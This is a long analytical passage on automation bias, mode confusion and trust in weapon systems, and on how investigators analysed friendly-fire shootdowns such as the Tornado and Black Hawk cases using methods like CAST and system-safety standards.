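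### Mode errors in the cockpit

Researchers first studied mode confusion in detail in airliners. An airliner's flight management system can climb, descend and follow a route in several modes, and it sometimes changes mode without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen height. In 1994 Nadine Sarter and David Woods published a study of 20 experienced airline pilots who flew scenarios on a simulator of this system. The scenarios included tasks and questions to test whether the pilots knew what the system was doing and would do next.

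The pilots managed routine tasks well but had difficulty in unusual situations where time was short, mostly because they lost track of the current mode or did not know how the modes worked together. The study shows that people can use a system competently for years with a wrong mental model of it, but without a comparison group, it does not show how much different training or displays would have helped.

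Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later recorded where 20 Boeing 747 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots spent far more time looking at basic readings such as speed and height than at the mode indicators. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the system had changed the mode. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but did not work out what the mode meant for the flight.

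The petty officer who launched the missile from the Taiwanese corvette in 2016 may have made the same mistake. Missile crews are probably more prone to it than airline crews, because pilots use most of their automation's modes on ordinary flights, while a missile crew may never have used automatic mode against a real target.

### Watching instead of doing

An operator can also lose situation awareness without misreading a mode. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 by having volunteers choose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The help ranged from none to full automation. The system then failed, and the volunteers had to choose routes themselves.

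After the automation failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide. Before the failure, they had noticed the basic information about as well as the others but were worse at saying what it meant. People who kept more control over the decision lost less awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

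Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation in a 2014 meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work while the system worked, but they performed worse and had less situation awareness when it failed. These declines were sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. For a weapon crew, that is roughly the difference between software that labels a track and software that recommends firing at it.

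The meta-analysis compared the order of results within each experiment, so it cannot show how many more errors a particular weapon's crew would make. Its finding may also depend on the laboratory tasks. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found little sign of this trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. Such operators regularly train for failures and work in teams, which may protect them. The trade-off is still plausible for weapon crews, but its size is uncertain.

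### Automation bias and complacency

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

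The automated aid failed to announce six events that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. In another six cases, the aid recommended a wrong action, which the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people check a machine too little because they trust it and have other things to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked volunteers to do two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they noticed nearly all the failures. People with several tasks evidently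 pay less attention to the one that a machine appears to be doing well.

Drivers have shown similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from a former president of Tesla, who admitted driving past exits while using the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Drivers need no special training to use Autopilot, so these cases are better evidence of complacency in general than of complacency among professional crews.

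An operator's own experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If software makes mistakes at a rate e, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

Chance of seeing no mistakes = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the software misidentifies 1% of aircraft, the chance that it identifies 300 in a row correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A crew that has watched it do so therefore cannot confidently rule out an error rate just under 1%. In airspace as busy as Iraq's in 2003, that rate would have meant hundreds of mistakes. The crew also learns very little if all 300 aircraft were flying in ordinary conditions and the software fails only in unusual ones.

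### Advice about aircraft

Weapon control combines reliable automation with very little time, and these experiments suggest that this combination is likely to cause trouble. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that people who receive a computer's solution under time pressure tend not to look for evidence against it. She studied systems for tasks such as redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, and advised against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly and the software may be wrong. Her paper drew largely on aviation research, so its conclusions about weapon crews were partly inferred.

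Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice on a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

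The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure rose to 25% among people with some knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

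But these percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The curve is therefore a better measure of willingness to take advice than of automation bias.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

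| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

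The third row is the better measure of risk, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimate accounts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The comparison cannot establish that West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, deserves credit for the cadets' results. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and covered nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the experiment. The design also could not test errors of omission, which matter a great deal for crews who wait for an alarm.

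### When people reject good advice

The same experiment appears to show that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier AI rounds, and the public in 45.1%. These figures are almost certainly too high. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they were counted as rejecting it in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. Most cadets were good at the task, so in many of those rounds the advice probably matched their first answer and they had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

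Better evidence of under-trust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike might cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They found no evidence of automation bias, and participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software.

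This finding is a useful correction to the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But participants who approved software recommendations less often than those from human officers could still miss the software's mistakes. They were also answering an experimenter's questions, without the pressure that officers who used Lavender described from commanders demanding more targets. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this was one study with clear limitations.

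Officer cadets in Australia paid little attention to labels that imitated those of image-recognition software, according to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 81 cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. They watched short video clips in which a person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried the labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

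In the clearer clips, the cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. The researchers then blurred the clips for a second group, in case the first group had seen them too well. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The second group had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even that difference was not statistically significant.

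In one set of clear clips from this experiment, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when he held an unusually shaped camera. Most cadets would therefore have shot the man with the camera, and correct labels produced no measurable improvement for these clips. The researchers think labels matter little when people are confident in what they see. That reasoning would not apply to a Patriot or Aegis crew, who cannot see the aircraft and depend on the machine for nearly everything they know about it.

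Civilian experiments suggest why people reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking task gave too little weight to AI predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse by adding work, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

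Whether people made a judgment before or after seeing the automated advice probably explains part of the conflict between these findings and Skitka's. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and many then defended it. Skitka's students were busy with another task and relied on the aid to alert them when something needed attention. Patriot crews were closer to the students, because the software had usually labelled a track before they formed an opinion of it. The Vincennes crew were more like the people in the aircraft experiments, because they had already decided that the aircraft was an F-14.

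### Can students and civilians stand in for trained crews?

Training does not remove the basic limits of attention, so studies of those limits can reasonably use students in place of trained operators. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, and the pilots made errors much like those of the students. When the automation falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who received the report shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, but there had been none. This resembles the Vincennes crew's false memories of a descent.

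Experience seems to make some automation errors more likely and others less likely. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more likely to miss events the automation had not announced. In a study of mammograms, however, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. Experienced people may be better at recognising a wrong answer but worse at noticing a missing alarm, because they have learned to rely on alarms that usually work. Two studies are too few to be sure of this.

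The West Point results are a reason not to apply civilian error rates to soldiers, but cadets also differ from weapon crews. They had a few minutes' practice at an unfamiliar task, no team around them and no fear of being hit. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but asked what shapes their trust in AI, which may differ from what they do with it. None of these experiments put trained air-defence operators at their own consoles with a fault they did not know about. The laboratory evidence therefore helps identify the kinds of error to expect, but is a poor guide to how often a real crew will make them.

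### Remedies that researchers have tried

Training people on a machine's failures seems to help, though not enough. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Yet about one student in five still followed a wrong diagnosis later, and the training made no clear difference to that proportion. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka's team taught students about automation bias. The students became less likely to follow wrong instructions from their automated aid, but no less likely to miss events that it had not announced.

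Bainbridge argued that such training can simulate only the faults instructors know about, so she recommended teaching general strategies and practising problems whose cause the trainee does not know. She warned against deliberately making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She suggested instead that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman and colleagues found support for this in 1996, when volunteers who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes became better at noticing automation failures afterwards.

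Telling people how much to trust a machine has had mixed results. John McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft, and showed half of them a continuously updated estimate of its confidence. Those pilots stalled less often than the others and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. At West Point, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Among all 9,000 adults in the earlier survey, describing an AI as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points.

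The cadets' caution was sensible, but it did not make them more accurate in this experiment, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A real confidence display would have the same weakness if it showed high confidence when the software was wrong. It can also make people less careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

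Explaining an automated system to its operators may reduce undue distrust but also lead them to trust it too much. In the Israeli research, more detailed information eliminated the gap between participants' approval of strikes recommended by software and those recommended by human officers. That is an improvement only if the extra strikes they approved were justified. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students used a detection aid to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. An explanation of why it might make mistakes restored their trust, including in cases where the aid did not deserve it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found, on several non-military tasks, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

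The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Students made fewer automation errors when Skitka's team told them they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the task, such as speed. Imposing accountability on the 25 airline pilots in the 1998 study did not reduce their errors, but the pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes. A threat of punishment after an accident may therefore do little to reduce errors among crews who already take their work seriously.

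Adding a second operator did not reduce errors in the 2000 experiment, where pairs of students missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as individuals did. Mosier and colleagues reported a similar result the following year with professional flight crews. Two people who trust the same display tend to make the same mistake, as several reviewers apparently did with the Minab record. A second person may be more useful with a different source of information, but these experiments did not test this.

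## How do investigators decide what caused such an accident?

Investigators' conclusions depend partly on who appointed them, what evidence they are allowed to see and whether their job is to prevent another accident or to find out who was at fault. Their method also affects what they find. Investigators who trace events back from the launch tend to stop at the person who fired, while those who examine the whole organisation find more causes but may struggle to say which mattered most.

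### Who investigates, and for what purpose

Armed forces investigate most of these accidents themselves. Outsiders take part mainly when an accident involves a civilian aircraft or when a government wants a broader review.

| Kind of inquiry | Who appoints it | What it can usually see | Main purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | A senior commander | The unit's classified records and its crew | Facts, fault and remedies | Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes |
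| Board of inquiry | The armed service | Classified records, wreckage and witnesses | Varies: prevention, or evidence for discipline and lawsuits | The RAF's Tornado inquiry |
| Civil aviation investigation | Usually the country where the aircraft crashed | Wreckage, flight recorders and air traffic records, but not necessarily military ones | Prevention | Iran's inquiry into Flight 752 |
| Outside expert panel | A government department | The documents and briefings that officials provide | Lessons for policy and equipment | The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot |

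An investigation's purpose affects what witnesses are willing to say. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that the local commander first ordered a safety investigation, in which the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality and keeps their evidence within its safety staff. The same day, the defense secretary replaced it with an accident investigation, which allowed more to be made public.

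Under the rules of the time, the new board's main job was to collect evidence for claims, lawsuits and disciplinary action, so witnesses had good reason to be careful. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the F-15 pilots' explanations immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder, so investigators had to rely on testimony for much of what the pilots saw and did.

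The board worked for 42 days, and GAO thought its investigation was extensive but found errors in it. For example, the board cited a commander who said that the senior officer aboard the radar aircraft had no authority to stop the fighters, although better-informed witnesses had told it that he did. The board's president also blamed the helicopters' incorrect IFF (identification friend or foe) code for the lack of a reply to the F-15s' signals. A later Air Force analysis concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply to some of those signals whatever code the helicopters were using, and nobody has established why they did not.

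### Why the chain of events stops at the operator

In an event-chain inquiry, investigators start with the harm and ask what happened just before it. In the Tornado case, the missile hit the aircraft because the crew fired, and the crew fired because their screen showed the aircraft as a missile. Their reasons for trusting the screen are harder to trace this way, because reasons such as their training and the software's design were conditions that had lasted for years rather than events that happened a moment earlier. McCarthy says this is why such inquiries often stop at the operator.

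An investigator who knows the outcome can see which reading of the evidence was right, so the operator's choice looks worse than it did at the time. Blaming one person also suggests an easy remedy, such as retraining or replacing them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns that fixing one such "root cause" after another can become a game of "whack a mole", in which the same accident happens again.

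Official inquiries do not always stop at the operator, and how far they look is partly the investigators' choice. The 1994 board began its chain of causes with the task force's failure to give clear guidance and ended it with the pilots' misidentification. A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people concentrated on two failures of individual performance, by the crew of the radar aircraft and by the pilots.

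### Leveson's method, applied to the Tornado

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out an alternative called CAST in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats accidents as failures of control. Anyone who controls something needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and an accurate picture of what they are controlling, which for a person is much the same as a mental model. Leveson thinks accidents happen most often when that picture is wrong.

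CAST has nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Define the hazard and the safety requirements that should have prevented it.
2. Draw who controls whom, including the orders that go down and the information that comes back up.
3. Set out the events, and find out why the physical safeguards did not work.
4. At each level above, ask what people were responsible for, what they did, what they knew and why it seemed right at the time.
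5. Look for failures of communication and for changes that gradually increased the risk, then make recommendations.

McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied this method to the Tornado shootdown. He defined three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of a missile battery, nobody correctly identified it as friendly, and the battery engaged it. Nobody can remove the first, because the aircraft and the batteries have to operate in the same area, so the safeguards have to deal with the other two.

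The control structure had an obvious weakness. A joint headquarters in Qatar oversaw separate air and land commands. The air command coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defences, but the Patriot batteries in Kuwait came under the land command. McCarthy's findings at each level come to this:

| Level | What it should have done | What happened | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
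| Patriot crew | Identify aircraft by more than one method | Relied on Mode 4, the encrypted IFF | They believed Mode 4 was enough, and the Army had trained them to trust the system |
| Tornado crew | Answer IFF signals | Flew home with a faulty IFF | They had set the switches correctly and saw no warning |
| Patriot battalion | Give the battery other ways to identify aircraft | Let it operate alone | Troops needed protection, and the battalion may have thought IFF was enough |
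| RAF air wing | Make sure the aircraft could identify itself | Checked only Mode 4, on the ground | It assumed that pilots would get a warning of any later fault |
| Land command | Tell batteries about friendly aircraft nearby | Gave them an incomplete air picture | Unknown |
| Air command | Allow for the batteries in its landing procedures | Ignored their positions | Unknown |
| Joint headquarters | Set rules for IFF checks and for aircraft near batteries | Left gaps in both | It believed that checks on the ground were adequate |

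The RAF inquiry had already looked beyond the crew without using CAST, and had found most of the faults in the lower half of this structure. McCarthy's additions are narrower. He points out that the battalion could have sent tighter criteria for recognising missiles over the voice relay, and the crew could have typed them in. The relay was too slow to check an aircraft in the minute before launch, but the battalion could have used it earlier to help set up the battery.

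McCarthy also asks why nobody noticed sooner that the Tornado was not responding to IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. A British missile unit normally checked the IFF of departing aircraft but logged no fault that night, and there is no record of any other unit reporting a problem during the mission. The official summary mentions the missile unit but does not explain why it logged no fault. He recommends IFF checks whenever an aircraft passes from one controller to another, so that a crew whose equipment had failed in flight would find out before approaching a missile battery.

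McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American reports, so he had little evidence of what senior commanders knew. He identifies what they failed to do but not why their decisions seemed reasonable, which CAST is supposed to explain. He also does not rank the causes. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, according to the RAF inquiry, but it is much less certain that better liaison between the two commands would have.

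### The Black Hawks and practical drift

The helicopters shot down in 1994 belonged to an operation protecting Kurds in northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying. An Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft, a flying radar station, tracked and directed the coalition's aircraft. Each morning, fighters were supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered.

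The lead F-15 pilot detected two slow, low-flying aircraft and interrogated them with IFF (identification friend or foe). In Mode 4, the correct reply appeared for only about a second. The AWACS crew first told him they had no radar contact there, and later reported one without saying it might be friendly. After a single fast pass, he identified the aircraft as Hinds, Russian-made helicopters that Iraq also flew. His wingman radioed "tally two", and later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The leader took the call as agreement, and each pilot fired a missile.

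In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook explains the accident through "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook was a US Army officer who studied organisations and had himself been a victim of friendly fire. In his theory, a group adopts a shortcut that saves work and causes no trouble, so the shortcut becomes normal. Other groups do the same with other rules. Each group still assumes that the others follow the written procedures, which becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly have to depend on one another.

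On the AWACS, for example, one controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and was supposed to pass them to a second controller when they entered it. According to Leveson and colleagues, crews did not normally hand over helicopters, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and handing them over twice seemed inefficient. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near its edge, and the second did not know they were there. When mountains hid the helicopters from radar, the symbol marking them as helicopters also disappeared from the crew's screens.

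Practical drift does not fully explain the accident. An official exception, not a local shortcut, allowed the Black Hawks to enter before the fighters had searched the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots about it. The AWACS crew also had no written procedure for controlling helicopters inside the zone, so they had adapted the rules for aeroplanes.

The task force commander wrongly assumed that every squadron had the list of the helicopters' flights, because the F-16 squadron he flew with included it in its briefings. The head of that squadron had made a special effort to get the list, which the F-15 squadron's leader had not done.

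It is less clear whether drift explains the F-15 pilots' failure to report an unidentified aircraft to the senior officer aboard the AWACS. A board representative told GAO that such reports may not have been common practice. But the director of operations had repeated the requirement about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an interception. That suggests the cause was indiscipline more than everyone gradually forgetting the rule.

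Researchers also disagree about Snook's reasoning. He attributes the missing handover to a broken console, which kept the two AWACS controllers from sitting together as usual. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat together. If so, their account fits practical drift better than Snook's does. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and says Snook relied on Jens Rasmussen's earlier idea of "migration to the boundary". In Rasmussen's version, pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes work toward the limit of what is safe.

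### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Snook concluded that the shootdown was "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", a phrase that combines the terms of two rival theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor see, and tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast that there is little chance to stop. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, though they may be rare. Additional safety measures can make things worse by creating new interactions.

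The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown resulted from an unexpected interaction between the Patriot missile system's automatic mode and the precaution of putting its launchers on standby.

Starting in the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly and had several people check the same thing. They let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank, and treated small errors as warnings.

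The Black Hawk case gives more support to the Berkeley researchers. Leveson and colleagues report that the AWACS controllers were on their first day working together and had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radars on to them, but the coalition gave them compatible radios only after the shootdown. Officials also told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the F-15s and that the F-15 pilots had no need to hurry. The pilots had time to stop, so the system was tightly coupled mainly because they acted so quickly.

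Both theories are difficult to disprove, because a supporter of the Berkeley researchers can blame any accident on an organisation that was not reliable enough, and a supporter of Perrow can attribute any long period without accidents to luck. A fair test would classify systems by their complexity and coupling, and organisations by their practices, before looking at accident records. If well-run organisations had about as many accidents as badly run ones with similar systems, Perrow would probably be right. If they had far fewer, the Berkeley researchers would have the better case, even if a few accidents still occurred.

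Weapons fire too rarely for such a test to rely on shootdowns alone. To be 95% confident that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 hits a friendly aircraft, researchers would need about 3,000 engagements without one such accident, and US Patriot units fought only 11 in 2003. Near misses would provide more data. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan used them to compare the theories and found more support for Perrow's. But no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident, so Perrow's opponents could also cite the record as evidence.

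The choice of theory affects the remedy. Better training and reporting make sense if the Berkeley researchers are right. If Perrow is right, it may be necessary to slow the system down, simplify it or stop using it in crowded airspace.

### Who should answer for the decision to fire?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) takes up her point that automation often shifts responsibility to operators only when something fails, without giving them the tools to intervene.

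This description partly fits the prison sentences after the accidental launch in Taiwan and the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director. In both cases, poor preparation by the service had contributed to the accident.

But the operator does not always take the blame. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Vincennes. After the Black Hawk shootdown, only the AWACS officer who directed the controllers faced a court-martial, and he was acquitted. Nine officers received administrative letters, and one received a letter of reprimand as a formal punishment. The two F-15 pilots were among those reprimanded, and the Air Force chief of staff later disqualified them from flying for three years.

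The case for holding commanders responsible is also strong. A commander has the authority to decide whether to fire, and can demand training and working equipment before a battle. If he can always blame faulty software or other people's poor planning, nobody may be held responsible for the deaths. Personal responsibility also gives commanders a reason to ask awkward questions in advance. Victims' families may reasonably want someone to be held accountable, as well as an analysis of the control structure.

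The Black Hawk testimony shows that the threat of punishment can make the facts harder to establish, but Leveson's view, which McCarthy summarises as "blame is the enemy of safety", is too strong. A commander usually has much more control than a junior operator, so holding the commander responsible need not conflict with Elish's concern about moral crumple zones. Blame should depend on the information, time and means a person had. The lead F-15 pilot had time for a second pass and a senior officer to consult, so he was not simply a moral crumple zone. The captain of the Gettysburg is a harder case, because he had the authority to hold fire but his crew did not know that the IFF was failing.

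### Secrecy and lessons learned

Under international civil aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. The rules restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, and call for the investigating country to publish its final report, within a year if possible. Confidential reporting schemes, such as the one NASA has run in the United States since 1976, publish pilots' accounts of near misses without their names, so one airline can learn from another's mistakes.

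These rules do not cover the loss of military aircraft. They are also of little help when a military weapon destroys an airliner, because foreign investigators cannot make the armed forces hand over their records, as the inquiry into Flight 752 showed.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew exactly how a battery recognises missiles, or when its identification friend or foe (IFF) system fails, could make an attacking aircraft look friendly. The military can also send classified reports to crews without publishing them. But sharing within the military is unreliable. In 2003, nobody warned the Patriot units in Kuwait about false missile tracks. Allies and outside researchers may learn even less, and cannot easily check whether the remedies worked.

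Publishing a report does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) recommends sharing lessons across the energy industry, where regulators have expressed concern about organisations' ability to learn. In the Black Hawk case, by contrast, commanders made important changes within 24 hours, long before the board reported. They put helicopter flights on the daily schedule, changed the rules of engagement and clarified the AWACS crew's duties.

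Publication also lets other people correct an inquiry's mistakes. The Black Hawk victims' families could question the board's report, and Congress could ask GAO to check it, but the Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had investigated possible crimes and decided on charges. A confidential safety investigation might have obtained more candid testimony, but people outside the Air Force would have had little chance to find its errors.

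## What can designers, testers and commanders do about it?

Most of the dangerous conditions in these accidents existed before anyone fired, so there was time to find them. Designers can make a weapon system show when its data are old or a sensor has failed. Testers can find out whether ordinary crews notice these warnings, and commanders can decide who may use automatic modes and who may stop an attack. These measures have drawbacks, and some would slow a crew's response to a real missile.

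### How much checking does the software need?

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard method for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment. The current edition appears to be the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1, Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition if officials approved.

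For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Software is harder to treat this way, because it does not wear out and makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. The standard therefore ranks software from 1 to 5 by how much control it has and how much harm it could do:

| What the software controls | Catastrophic harm | Critical harm | Marginal harm | Negligible harm |
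|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or it displays something that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete the command, or the software informs a critical decision, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
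| Influential: it informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard classes any death as catastrophic. For rank 1 software, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Rank 2 doesn't require analysis of the code, and rank 3 doesn't require analysis of the design or the code. Rank 4 requires only safety tests, and rank 5 requires no safety analysis or tests. If a programme skips the work required for rank 1, the standard treats the result as a high risk, which a senior official must formally accept.

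The standard's terms differ from those in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Under the standard, software that automatically fires a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an independent safeguard has time to stop it.

A rank is accurate only if the assumptions about the operator are realistic. Engineers might put Patriot's semi-automatic mode in the "redundant" row, because a soldier has to give the order to fire, and rank the software 2. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, almost no information from other sources and instructions to trust the system, so they were not an independent safeguard. A realistic assessment would move the software up a row to rank 1 and require someone to examine the code. This ranking is an illustration, not the Army's.

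Boeing made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push the nose down without the pilots' command. Kahn and colleagues quote American accident investigators, who studied three flights and found that the pilots' responses "did not match the assumptions" Boeing had used to classify hazards.

Organisations can also adapt the standard. A U.S. Air Force supplement for one of its test centres treats medium and low risks as low, and lets a squadron commander or director approve them. That saves paperwork, but fewer senior people see the medium risks. A newer, stricter rule has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software since September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

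Under the standard, engineers who find a hazard should remove it by design if they can. If they can't, they should add a physical or automatic safeguard, then a warning, and rely on procedures and training last. The Taiwanese navy's new rule about safety connectors is a procedure, so it is among the weakest of these measures.

The ranking determines how thoroughly engineers check, but it doesn't help them decide what to check for. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft met the software's criteria for one, so engineers who checked the code against those criteria might have found nothing wrong.

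### A hazard analysis of one unsafe order

Analysts use Nancy Leveson's CAST method to explain past accidents and her related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for ways future ones could happen. In STPA, they list the losses they want to prevent and diagram who controls whom. For each order, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. Then they work out how each dangerous case could arise, including when no part has failed.

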